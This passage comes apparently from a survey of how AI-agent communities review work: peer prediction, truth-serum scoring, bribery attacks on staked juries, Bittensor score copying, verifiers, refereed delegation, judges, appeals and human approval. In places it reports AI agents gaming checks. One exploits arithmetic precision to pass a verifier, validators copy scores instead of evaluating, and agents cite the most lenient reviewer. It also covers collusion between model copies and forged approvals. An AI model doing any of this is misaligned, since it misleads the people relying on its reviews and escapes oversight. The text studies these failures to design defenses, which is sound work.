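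Honest reviewers in the example agree on the same contribution 58% of the time and match on different ones 52.9% of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.051 points on average. Two reviewers who approve everything match every time in both comparisons and earn nothing. The scoring doesn't require an estimate of how much work is valid, only the assumption that two reviewers' honest verdicts on the same contribution are positively correlated.

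This works for two possible verdicts. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) extended it to more than two in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*. Their method, Correlated Agreement, counts two verdicts as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For example, one reviewer's "minor error" and another's "serious error" count as agreement if they coincide that often. The paper proves that no other equilibrium earns reviewers a higher reward than honesty, and that honesty earns more than not reading the work.

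But the method may not reward fine distinctions. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that lying always lowers a reviewer's expected reward if no two verdicts have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations with the others. If "minor error" and "serious error" have the same pattern, a reviewer can report one in place of the other without lowering that reward.

These guarantees assume that a reviewer learns one thing about each contribution and can only report it or misreport it, but a language model can base its verdict on many features, such as writing quality. Suppose half the contributions are well written, and two copies of a model approve exactly those. Their verdicts always match on the same contribution and match half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5 points, almost ten times as much as honest reviewers. This can happen without coordination,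 because shared training may give the copies the same preferences in prose.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proposes a payment for language models that makes a stronger promise. For two verdicts, it depends on the determinant

$$ad-bc$$

where *a* is how often both reviewers approve, *d* is how often both reject, and *b* and *c* are how often they disagree in each direction. In the example, this is 0.41 × 0.17 − 0.21², or 0.026. A reviewer who hides half the flaws it finds cuts the determinant in half, whatever the other reviewer does, so lying never raises the payment. If the other reviewer approves everything, though, the determinant is zero and honesty earns nothing either. The two copies that judge by writing style would reach 0.25.

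### Verdicts that are more common than reviewers expected

Under Drazen Prelec's 2004 *Bayesian Truth Serum*, each reviewer gives a verdict and forecasts how the others will vote. In 2017, Prelec and two colleagues used the same two questions for a voting rule that picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

Suppose 60% of reviewers call a contribution valid, but on average they predicted that 75% would. "Invalid" got 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the rule returns "invalid" even though most reviewers voted "valid".

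This can be the right answer if flaws are easy to miss. Suppose 90% of reviewers approve valid work, 60% approve invalid work, and the odds that a contribution is valid are 4 to 3. A reviewer who approves thinks the work has a two-in-three chance of being valid and predicts 80% approval. A reviewer who rejects thinks the chance is one in four and predicts 67.5%. If the work is invalid, 60% approve it, which is below the average forecast of 75%. If it is valid, 90% approve it, which is above the average forecast of 79%. The rule gives the right answer in both cases, while a majority vote accepts the work either way.

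The Bayesian Truth Serum pays reviewers by the same principle. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use this version of the score:

$$\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j \bar x_j\log\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

The first part is positive if the reviewer's verdict *k* has a larger share of the votes, *x̄*, than the reviewers predicted, *ȳ* (a geometric mean of their forecasts). The second part penalizes the reviewer's own forecast, *y*, for being wrong. For the invalid contribution, the scores are:

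| | Reviewers who approve | Reviewers who reject |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the votes | 60% | 40% |
| Forecast of approvals | 80% | 67.5% |
| Score for the verdict | −0.22 | 0.50 |
| Score for the forecast | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Total | −0.32 | 0.49 |

The reviewers who approved lost points on this contribution, but they had no reason to lie. Before the count, each expected a verdict score of 0.02 for approving and −0.33 for rejecting.

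The reviewers must know the percentages and agree on them, though the software doesn't need to know them. There must also be many reviewers, because with only ten, chance typically moves the share of approvals by about 15 points, as much as the gap between 60% and 75%. The scores in this version always add up to zero, so a group scores no worse by being lazy. If everyone approves without reading and predicts that everyone will, each reviewer scores zero, which is also the average for honest work. And if forecasts help decide the result, a reviewer can help get a paper rejected by predicting that everyone will approve it.

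The rule depends on an informed minority, which shared training removes. If a panel consists of copies that all miss a flaw, 95% may approve the work after predicting that 80% would. "Valid" is then both the popular answer and the surprisingly popular one, so the rule accepts the flawed work.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that the rule has little to offer language models, because they think the models have less systematic bias to correct than human crowds. They calculated the forecasts from how often the models' answers coincide, and proved that the right answer's average lead over a neutral baseline is at least as large under majority voting as under the rule. The proof doesn't show which method picks the right answer more often. They also shuffled the answer labels at random, so any general preference for one label averages out. In review, "valid" and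 "invalid" aren't interchangeable, so a panel's tendency to approve too readily wouldn't average out in this way, and the rule can correct that kind of bias.

### Peer prediction with language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to written answers. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first on its own and then given another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If its answer raises the estimate from 10% to 30%, for example, it scores log 3, or about 1.1. The score can be calculated without knowing the right answer because it depends only on the expert's probability estimates.

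Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy even though the expert model used in the scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

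In another test, AI judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest from deceptive answers when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, which is promising for a community whose authors are stronger than its reviewers. But the theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion largely to further research. Models that share a misconception can also predict one another's wrong answers well.

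Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian Truth Serum to train a model against *sycophancy*, the tendency to adopt whatever opinion the user seems to hold. A reviewer with this habit might drop a correct objection when the author pushes back. The model answered each true-or-false question several times, each time predicting how its other answers would split, and training rewarded the answers with the best scores, without using an answer key. Under pressure from a user, the model changed its answer 4% of the time after training, down from 23%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%.

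The Peer Truth Serum had a similar effect, while two other variants of the Bayesian Truth Serum didn't reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers explains the difference, but they tested only four methods on one dataset. Their reward encourages the model to say what it already believes. This helps if user pressure caused the mistake, but it won't correct a false belief learned from training data.

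### Juries with money at stake

Some blockchain projects settle disputes by having people risk money on their verdicts. Kleros, an online court, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its token, and larger deposits raise the chance of selection. Jurors who vote with the majority earn fees, and the others can lose part of their deposits. UMA runs an *oracle*, a service that reports facts about the outside world to programs on a blockchain. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless someone else disputes it in time. If it is disputed, holders of UMA's token vote on it, and those who have staked more tokens get more votes.

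Both are forms of output agreement. They rely on each voter expecting the others to choose the true answer. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that exploits this reliance.

Suppose a contribution is invalid, and each juror who votes with the majority earns 10 points. An attacker promises 11 points to every juror who votes "valid", but only if "valid" loses.

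| | Most others vote "invalid" | Most others vote "valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "invalid" | 10 | 0 |
| Vote "valid" without the bribe | 0 | 10 |
| Vote "valid" with the bribe | 11 | 10 |

The bribe makes voting "valid" pay more whatever the other jurors do, so it is a *dominant strategy*. If all the jurors follow it, "valid" wins, the court pays them their usual 10 points and the attacker pays nothing. The attacker compensates jurors if the attack fails, so they don't need to believe it will work. They must trust the attacker's promise, though, so the attacker might lock the money in a program that pays automatically. With 101 jurors, "valid" can lose with at most 50 votes, so locking up 550 points would cover every case.

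The obvious defenses raise the amount the attacker must set aside, but not necessarily the amount the attacker pays. In Kleros, each appeal goes to a jury of twice the previous size plus one. The attacker needs 11 points to cover a jury of 3, and 165 to cover a jury of 31 after three appeals. The attacker still pays nothing if the jurors in the last round accept the bribe.

A community could also let each round of voting decide who earned the reward in the round before. An attacker would then have to corrupt every later round too. Buterin points out that one expensive success in a much later round could defeat this protection, because jurors in all the earlier rounds would expect the attacker to win and vote to match.

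He prefers large deposits, with more of each deposit at risk when the vote is close. If a juror on the losing side stands to lose 1,000 points, the bribe has to exceed 1,010 instead of 10. The attack still works, but few attackers could afford to promise that much.

Jurors could try to take the attacker's money by arranging for 49% of them to vote "valid" and lose. But each juror would then do better by voting "valid" too, and the arrangement would collapse.

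UMA pays its voters in a token that would presumably lose value if people stopped trusting the oracle. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, notes this defence against bribery. The potential loss gives large holders a reason to refuse a bribe. But a small holder's vote seldom changes the result, so a small holder can take the bribe and hope that others protect the token.

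Permanently secret ballots would help more, because the attacker couldn't tell whom to pay. Commit-reveal eventually publishes every vote, so the community would need a trusted server or more elaborate cryptography to keep ballots secret.

Buterin notes that a similar bribe should work against Bitcoin, which has survived anyway, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic. AI agents could be more or less resistant to bribes than those participants. An agent instructed to report what it found may ignore the offer, while one that its operator trained to earn as much as possible could read the attacker's program and accept within seconds.

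### Bittensor's validators

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays for machine-learning work through many markets, called subnets, each with its own task. "Miners" do the work, such as answering prompts, and "validators" score it. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains how the network turns the scores into payments, with 41% of each subnet's new tokens going to miners and 41% to validators. Each validator's influence is proportional to its stake, the tokens it and its backers have deposited.

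The main safeguard is *clipping*. For each miner, the software finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake have matched or exceeded, and lowers every score above it to that level. Suppose four validators score one miner:

| Validator | Share of stake | Score | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 25% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C | 20% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D | 20% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

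Validators with 45% of the stake gave at least 0.25, but that isn't enough stake to set the limit there. Validators with 80% gave at least 0.20, so the limit is 0.20. Capping scores at 0.20 lowers the stake-weighted total from 0.28 to 0.19, so D's attempt to favour the miner has little effect. If D held half the stake, the limit would be 0.60 and D's score would count in full.

A validator earns more if it supports miners that other validators also rate highly, and less if it scores a miner above the limit. This again rewards agreement, and Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes how some validators exploited this. They stopped evaluating miners, calculated the consensus from other validators' public scores and submitted that. Copiers could earn more per token than any honest validator, because their scores matched the consensus, while honest scores differ from it a little.

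Bittensor counters copying with commit-reveal, which encrypts new scores for a set period so that copiers can see only old ones. This makes copying less profitable only if the miners' performance changes during that period.

Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) simulated a copier with 5% of the stake on 30 subnets, using real scores and delays of up to about 23 hours. Some delay brought the copier's earnings per token below the median validator's on 20 subnets, but no delay tested did so on the other 10. Even on those 20, the copier earned more than it would have by handing its tokens to an honest validator, who would keep 18% of the proceeds. The comparison also leaves out the cost of evaluating miners, which the copier avoids. Longer delays also make good new miners wait longer for recognition.

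Commit-reveal should work better for reviewing papers and proofs than for scoring miners, since a new contribution has no old scores to copy. A lazy reviewer could still guess a score from the author's past work.

Opentensor proposes peer prediction where nobody can check the quality of the work, and also suggests occasional tests with known answers. If a validator gains 10 points by skipping an evaluation, and 5% of items are tests that it would then fail, a penalty of 200 points per failure cancels the gain on average. The penalty also works against colluding reviewers, as long as they can't recognise the tests.

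*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts held a majority of it. Clipping gives little protection against a group that small. Miners' rewards correlated much more strongly with stake (0.50 to 0.80) than with validators' trust in their work (0.10 to 0.30).

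Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which runs its own decentralized AI project. Their figures may be out of date, because Bittensor changed how it values subnets the day after their data ends. They propose capping each account's stake, but an operator could get around the cap by splitting its tokens among several accounts.

### Reviewers who compete with the author

A small reward for honesty will not persuade a reviewer to approve a rival's paper if that means its own paper loses a place. Suppose 100 agents each submit a paper, the community has room for 20, and the agents review one another. Each agent can improve its own chances by marking down the others.

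Excluding agents' scores of their own work removes one source of bias. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models scored one another's answers. On the TruthfulQA test, the average score a model received from the others had a correlation of 0.90 with its accuracy, compared with 0.54 for the score it gave itself. But the models had nothing to gain from a high rank, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would mark down rivals to win.

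A selection rule is *impartial* if an agent's verdicts never affect whether its own work is selected. *Sum of Us* (Alon and colleagues, 2009) studied communities in which each agent can vote for any number of others, and the rule should select those with the most votes. It proved that no impartial rule without randomness can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best choice's votes.

Suppose there is one place to fill and only agents A and B can vote. Each can vote for the other or abstain.

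1. If A is the only agent with a vote, the rule has to select A, since anyone else has no votes. If B is the only one, it has to select B.
2. If A and B vote for each other, the rule can select at most one of them. Say it selects A.
3. B can now withdraw its vote for A. B is then the only agent with a vote, so the rule has to select B.

B's own ballot has changed whether B wins, so the rule isn't impartial. If the rule selects B in the second step, the same happens with the names reversed.

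In 2013, Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin found a related conflict in communities where each agent must nominate exactly one other. No impartial rule without a random element can ensure both that an agent always wins if everyone else nominates it and that an agent never wins if nobody nominates it.

The community can get around this by splitting the agents at random into two groups, counting only the votes that the first group casts for members of the second, and selecting the winner from the second. The most popular agent has a 50% chance of being in the second group, and each of its supporters then has about the same chance of being in the first. On average, the winner therefore has at least a quarter of the votes that the most popular agent received. If that agent received 40 votes, the winner will have at least 10 on average, and usually more.

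With more places, the two groups can judge each other. The 100 authors could form two groups of 50, with ten places reserved for each. An agent's verdicts then affect only the other group's ten places, so it gains nothing by marking anyone down. However, the best papers may not divide evenly. If 12 of the best 20 are in one group, two of them lose their places to weaker papers from the other. Even with perfect rankings, a random split excludes about 1.6 of the best 20 papers on average.

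Two agents in different groups can still agree to favour each other's papers, and an operator with agents in both groups can arrange this alone. The community should therefore put all of an operator's agents in the same group, as far as it can identify operators. An impartial rule also gives agents no reason to review carefully, since a random verdict doesn't harm their own papers. The community still needs payments or test items to encourage careful reviews.

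## When should a single judge or an automatic check decide?

Payments, reputation scores and impartial selection rules are ways to get honest opinions from reviewers. If a program can test the work, the community doesn't need those opinions, and an operator with a thousand fake accounts can't change the result.

### A platform where programs decide

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public site where agents work on open mathematical problems. Each problem has a *verifier*, a program that takes a proposed solution and returns a score. Agents can download the verifier and run it before submitting. The site then runs it again and updates a public leaderboard. To take first place, a solution has to beat the current best by a minimum margin, so that rounding differences don't count as discoveries.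 Agents can read the best solutions so far and discuss them on a message board, but nobody votes on them.

One mathematical problem is to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in eleven. A list of 594 positions proves that at least 594 balls fit in eleven dimensions, and a program can check the list by measuring the distance between each of the 176,121 pairs.

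The site opened in March 2026, and by May agents had beaten the previous best scores listed for 11 of its 15 problems. On the eleven-dimensional problem, the record rose from 593 balls to 604. Several agents improved a nearly valid arrangement of 594, and one called KawaiiCorgi made it exact. The researchers then had agents extend the method to 604. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) credits the site with the new bound.

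The verifier can't check whether a high-scoring result is new, so somebody has to search the literature. On a problem related to the prime number theorem, the agents raised the best listed score from 0.921 to 0.995. But another AI system had produced the 0.921 solution, and the researchers say people already knew much better ones, so beating it doesn't show that the agents did better than people.

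### What a check can miss

An automatic check tests only what its specification covers. Suppose an agent reports that its program classifies images with 92% accuracy. A test suite can confirm that the agent's code calculates accuracy correctly, even if the agent measured accuracy on the program's training images.

A mistake in the check also becomes the community's mistake, as it did in DeepMind's swarm. In a milder case on EinsteinArena, an agent reduced the overlap between the 594 balls to about 10⁻⁵⁰. The arrangement was still invalid, but standard computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits and can't reliably detect such a small overlap. The researchers had to rewrite the verifier to use 80 digits. The agent later rounded certain values in its solution to whole numbers, which removed the overlap completely.

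Automatic checks can also reject valid work. In July 2026, the maintainers of Epoch AI's *open problems* benchmark removed two problems because their verifiers wouldn't reliably accept correct solutions. The benchmark has 50 other problems.

Someone therefore has to review the check itself. On the Lean leaderboard for AI-written proofs, new problem statements are reviewed before they join the collection, and software verifies the proofs that agents submit.

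Whether to publish a check depends on how completely it covers the standard. EinsteinArena can publish the program that measures every pair of balls, because with precise enough arithmetic only a valid arrangement will pass. A test suite covers only some inputs, and an agent that knows them can write a program that works only on those inputs. This is a good reason to keep some tests hidden, as Vaid recommends.

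Automatic checks of ordinary prose can be much less reliable. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a checker that decided which AI answers to publish. The checker accepted 291 of 302 answers labelled as unsupported. A method that compared answers directly with their evidence accepted only 41, but also rejected more of the supported answers.

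### What a finished paper cannot show

Some checks fail because they lack information. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, list four things that a reviewer can't establish from a computational study's finished paper and files alone:

- whether the agent carried out the approved study or a different one
- whether the results account for every planned run
- whether the claims stay within the approved scope
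- whether a person with the authority to approve the study did so

Suppose an agent plans 24 training runs and four of them crash. If the paper reports only the other 20, its numbers can still be consistent, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the plan has no reason to ask about the missing four.

Waks and Glocker propose a *study contract*, which records the question, data, comparisons, planned runs and required evidence before the work starts. The agent can propose changes but can't edit the approved version. Software compares the contract with records of what the agent ran. If four of 24 runs crash, all 24 still count, and retrying a crashed run doesn't add a 25th.

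Even a skilled reviewer sometimes needs to see the contract to decide whether work is valid. Suppose one contract requires a certain results file and another makes it optional, and two agents, one under each contract, submit identical packages without the file. Only one agent has broken its contract, but a reviewer who sees just the packages cannot tell which.

Waks and Glocker tested which faults reviewers could find without the contract. They wrote eight study packages, made a faulty copy of each, and showed the packages one at a time to 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

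| Fault in the package | Models that flagged it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Records of the approved and executed studies don't match | 18 |
| Compared methods got unequal training | 17 |
| Broad claim with only internal evidence | 17 |
| Files needed to reconstruct the study are missing from the bundle | 17 |
| The agent changed the content of a run | 16 |
| A file differs from its recorded fingerprint | 16 |
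| No statement of how the agent divided the data | 2 |
| A required results file is missing | 1 |

The models nearly always noticed when one part of a package contradicted another. They seldom flagged the last two faults, but they never called a faulty package clean. They mostly abstained, which was reasonable because their instructions told them to abstain when they lacked enough information and not to treat missing evidence as a defect.

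A program that had the contracts caught all eight faults and wrongly blocked none of the clean packages. As Waks and Glocker acknowledge, this doesn't show that programs are better reviewers, because the program also knew which rule to apply to each package. Their study is small and hasn't been peer reviewed.

Keeping to a contract doesn't make a result true, and an agent rewarded for keeping to it could propose trivial studies that are easy to complete. Comparing the contract with the records of what the agent ran is also worthless if the agent can alter those records.

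### Challenging a result one step at a time

The alphaXiv project found that rerunning code reveals errors that reviewers miss when they only read the paper, but repeating every computation would take a lot of computing power. A community can instead let a result stand unless another agent challenges it, and settle any challenge by running a tiny part of the computation.

This approach is called *refereed delegation*. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work by Feige and colleagues, who studied a weak referee that relies on competing parties, at least one of them honest. Truebit, the system in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), uses this approach for computations too long to run on a blockchain. A *solver* does the work elsewhere and posts the result. Anyone may challenge the result, and if nobody does, the solver gets paid.

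Suppose a solver has run a computation of a million steps, and a challenger gets a different result. Both have saved the state of the computer's memory after every step. They can find the source of the disagreement by halving:

1. The two agree on the state before the first step and disagree on the state after the last.
2. The solver publishes a hash of its state after step 500,000.
3. The challenger compares the hash with its own. If they match, the two must diverge somewhere in the second half. If they don't, the two have already diverged in the first half.
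4. They repeat this on the half that contains the disagreement, until a single step is left.
5. The referee runs that step and rules for whoever got it right.

If the solver made its mistake at step 700,000, for example, the two match at 500,000, differ at 750,000 and match at 625,000. After three rounds, only 125,000 steps remain in dispute. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a million steps take 20 rounds. A billion steps take 30 rounds, and the referee still runs only one step.

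A dishonest solver can't avoid detection by lying about the halfway states, because the disputed stretch always starts with a state that the honest challenger accepts and ends with one that it rejects. When one step is left, the solver is therefore claiming a wrong output from a correct input, and the referee will see this. If the solver is honest and the challenger isn't, the last step is correct and the challenger loses.

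*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) describes a faster exchange. One party writes out the result of every step, and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. If each step combines two earlier values, the referee looks up those values and the claimed result, and checks them. For a computation of *m* steps, the number of bits that the referee has to read is at most

$$\log_2 m+3$$

For a million steps, this is about 23, with 20 to identify the step and three for the values. The drawback is that the first party has to write out a million results. The same method suits long proofs, because the author has already written out every line.

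### What a challenge procedure needs

A challenge procedure needs only one honest agent to check the work, while a majority vote needs more than half of the reviewers to be right. But if solvers are nearly always honest, checking costs money and earns nothing. Agents may then stop checking, and solvers can cheat safely. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) suggests choosing several solvers for each task, who must each submit an answer and evidence that they worked independently. If their answers differ, the dispute procedure starts. The community could also occasionally plant faulty results and reward the agents that challenge them.

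*Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) designs payments that make honest work the best choice for two rational solvers, so the referee doesn't have to verify anything. The referee needs only enough time and memory for a computation that grows with the logarithm of the original task's size. The analysis assumes that each solver maximizes its own payoff, which may not be true of two agents with the same operator.

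A community also has to discourage baseless challenges, for instance by requiring a deposit that the challenger loses if it is wrong. With a reward *R* and a deposit *D*, a challenge is profitable on average when the probability that the challenger is right is greater than

$$\frac{D}{R+D}$$

If the reward is 100 points, a deposit of 50 discourages agents that are less than one-third sure, and a deposit of 300 discourages those less than three-quarters sure. A large deposit saves the referee time but can keep out an agent that has found a real mistake and has too few points to cover the deposit.

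The challenger must have the program and all the data. Otherwise a solver could prevent any challenge by withholding a file, so the community should not accept a result until the materials are available.

The computation also has to be exactly repeatable. Two honest agents can train the same neural network and get slightly different results, because graphics chips may add numbers in different orders and round them differently. A language model may also give a different answer each time. The community can sometimes solve this by fixing the software and random seeds, or by recording a model's answers and treating them as data. If it can't, agents can still check whether their final results match within a margin of error, but they can't reliably trace a disagreement to one wrong step.

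### Communities with an appointed judge

A referee that runs one step can't decide whether a study was worth doing or whether its conclusion is fair. Some communities give these decisions to a particular agent or person.

*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) presents ClawdLab, which organizes agents into small laboratories, each run by an agent called the principal investigator. When another agent finishes a task, any member can file a critique that names specific problems, and the laboratory has to resolve it before a vote. Only the principal investigator can open the vote, after using outside tools to check that the evidence meets the laboratory's requirements. At least half of the active members, and no fewer than two, must vote to approve or reject, and the majority decides. With ten active members, three can therefore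 accept a result if only five vote.

Weidener and colleagues argue that fake accounts can't get bad work accepted, because the principal investigator has to verify the evidence first. This leaves a dishonest principal investigator as the main danger. But fake accounts could still vote down good work, and a principal investigator could block it by never opening a vote. The principal investigator can also do any type of task itself, so it may control the vote on its own work. The platform logs every decision publicly, but this helps only if somebody reads the log.

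The evidence on ClawdLab comes from one illustrative project about errors in protein databases. Agents reviewed literature and one wrote a summary, but Weidener and colleagues don't report whether the laboratory accepted the right findings.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a much larger community of about 10,000 agents. A few hundred principal investigators compete for computing time. Three AI judges score each proposal, one on whether the method supports the claim, one on whether the work is worth the resources it would use, and one on whether it is bold enough. A human "mayor" writes the calls for proposals, chooses which laboratories receive them, sets the judges' instructions and controls the total budget, but doesn't assign work.

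The panel decides which research to pay for, not which finished results are valid. For that, the city has *skeptics*, agents who apply for money to repeat other agents' studies. They never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check.

Laboratories have submitted about 150 proposals so far, and a few dozen have become projects. The best-known finding concerns training a language model by starting from a smaller trained one. One laboratory reported that this method reached the same quality with about 30% less computation, even counting the computation used to train the smaller model. Several laboratories that had never exchanged messages tested whether the method still saves computation by that measure, and they didn't all agree. The mayor has issued a new call to settle the disagreement.

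Leaving a result unsettled when replications disagree makes sense, because a forced verdict would hide the disagreement from agents that want to use the work. But nobody outside the project has reviewed these papers, and Asaria and colleagues haven't compared the city with another form of organization on the same budget. Neither they nor Weidener and colleagues have measured how often their community's decisions are right.

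### Agreeing in advance what would prove a claim wrong

A community can avoid much of the argument over a verdict by setting the test before the results are in. *How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) follows one claim on AITRAP, a platform where agents build on one another's entries in six problem areas. Some entries, called bridges, continue an entry from a different area. By 20 October 2026, five of nine bridges had come from the same family of entries, and the claimant predicted that this family would keep its majority.

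The claim at first didn't define "bridge" or "family", or specify which data would settle the question. Other agents challenged it three times, and the claimant revised the rule after each challenge. The final rule was to count the bridges in the first snapshot that contained at least 20. The claimant would declare the prediction false and give up its stake if fewer than half came from the family, or if no snapshot qualified by 25 November.

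The deciding snapshot arrived on 25 October, more than three days after the claimant had published the final rule. Only 9 of the 79 bridges (11.4%) came from the family, and the claimant withdrew the claim as promised. No judge had to interpret the claim, because the challengers had already forced the claimant to state what it meant.

The rule also required the counting program to classify the nine early bridges correctly before anyone used it on the rest. The first version failed because it compared a shortened identifier with full ones, so it never found a match and would have reported 0 of 79. This wouldn't have changed the verdict, but the same bug would have refuted a true claim. Any community can test a check on cases with known answers before relying on it.

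This is a single case, and one of its authors belongs to the AITRAP project. The claimant also settled the rule after seeing some of the data. When the claimant tried to withdraw the claim by marking it "refuted", the platform returned an error because its software had no such status.

### The case for one judge, and the risks

A single judge can settle a dispute quickly and apply the same standard every time. If the judge is consistent, its verdicts can't contradict one another the way a panel's majority verdicts can. A single judge is also easier to hold responsible. When three of five anonymous reviewers accept a faulty proof, it is hard to say who should answer for it, but a community can examine a named judge's record and replace the judge.

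A judge that applies the same standard every time will repeat its errors if the standard is wrong, and language models have some predictable biases. They may share an author's mistakes, as Kim and colleagues' judges did, and they may rate their own writing more highly. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise text they had written, and that training a model to do this better also made it favour its own text more. Removing the author's name may therefore not prevent this bias, and a judge from a different model family than the author's is safer. The order of submissions can also affect judgements, so Research City's judges score each proposal separately.

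A judge that reads arguments can also be persuaded by bad ones. An author has to persuade only one judge, rather than half of a panel, and can try different wordings on its own copy of the judge's model until one works. The judge should therefore rule only on evidence it can test.

*Capture* means that somebody with an interest in the outcome gains control of the judge. They might bribe or replace the judge, but authors can get much the same result by choosing who judges them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues let two agents send drafts of their papers to three outside AI review tools and to a separate agent that saw only the finished document. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were much more critical. Both agents gave the lenient review too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Human experts later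 rejected both papers.

The critical reviews contained many of the same objections the experts raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents gave both about equal weight and mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. According to R&D World, one agent's own reviewer usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the human expert rejected outright.

These are only two runs, and they don't show that the critical reviewers were accurate. Both papers were poor, so a tool that rejected everything would have looked just as good. But the community can easily prevent authors from seeking out a judge who will give the verdict they want by choosing the judge before the work arrives, keeping every review on record, and asking the judge to say which objections justify rejection.

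Overload is harder to avoid when submissions cost almost nothing. One small call for proposals in Research City attracted nearly 100. A human mayor who spent 15 minutes on each would need about 25 hours. An AI judge could read them much faster, but somebody would still have to check its decisions. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications, limiting the number from each laboratory or filtering them before a full review. Filtering is the riskiest option because it can reject good work before anyone has reviewed it fully.

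### Appeals and human authority

Appeals to an equally accurate judge raise accuracy only if that judge makes different mistakes and agents appeal wrong decisions more often than right ones. Suppose the first judge is right in 85 of 100 cases. A second judge, equally accurate but with independent mistakes, decides the appeals. If the losing side appeals every case, the second judge replaces every decision and is also right in 85. If agents appeal only the 15 wrong decisions and 5 of the right ones, the second judge gets 17 of those 20 right, and the total rises to 97. If the second judge is a copy of the first, it repeats every verdict and the total stays at 85.

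A community needs a different judge for appeals and a way to discourage hopeless ones, such as a deposit. It also has to let agents other than the author appeal, because an author has no reason to contest a false acceptance of its own work. Agents that try to use the result are the most likely to notice that kind of mistake.

Communities differ in who makes the final decision. In ClawdLab, people can watch and comment but can't vote or overrule the agents. In Research City, the mayor's firmest control is the computing budget. Asaria and colleagues point out that agents could learn to write the calls and the judges' instructions, which are only text, but couldn't enlarge the budget by writing.

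Waks and Glocker would require a person to approve a study's design, any exemption from its requirements, its use of data and the release of its report. An agent could prepare these requests, but the person would have to confirm each through a separate login, because an agent can write "approved" in a chat. In one audit, their software refused 11 of 14 unauthorized actions, and the audit did not test the other three.

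Approval can also become outdated. If a person approves a paper and an agent then rewrites its main claim, the record still shows the approval, even though the person never approved the new text. Tiltack and colleagues propose that each approval cover one exact version and permit one publication, so any important edit requires a new approval. They have tested these rules mainly on formal models, not in everyday publishing. The rules also can't correct an approval from someone who didn't read the paper properly.

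Human authority is useful only if people have time to exercise it. In DeepMind's swarm, nobody read the complaints until the run was over. A community that promises human review should set a deadline for it and suspend the disputed work in the meantime, at least when other agents are already building on that work.

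## How do voting, reputation and central adjudication compare, and how can they be combined?

People can't review everything that agents produce, so a community has to choose which cases they review. With *escalation*, every contribution goes through a procedure that takes little time and effort, and only the difficult ones go on to a procedure that takes more. Johnson's Deliberative Curation protocol, which he designed for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, combines voting, reputation and adjudication in this way.

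### From silence to a vote to an arbiter

A contribution can pass through up to three stages.

1. **No objection.** Software announces the contribution to agents that follow the topic. Any established agent may object, but it has to give a reason. If nobody objects within a set time, such as three hours (or six for a sensitive topic), the community accepts the contribution.
2. **Weighted vote.** An objection leads to an optional discussion with a time limit, and then to a vote that stays secret until it closes. Each reviewer votes +1, 0 or −1. Software multiplies each vote by a weight based on the reviewer's reputation and adds up the results.
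3. **Arbitration.** If the total is too low to accept the contribution and too high to reject it, a trusted agent or a panel decides. If agents contest that decision too, human administrators take over.

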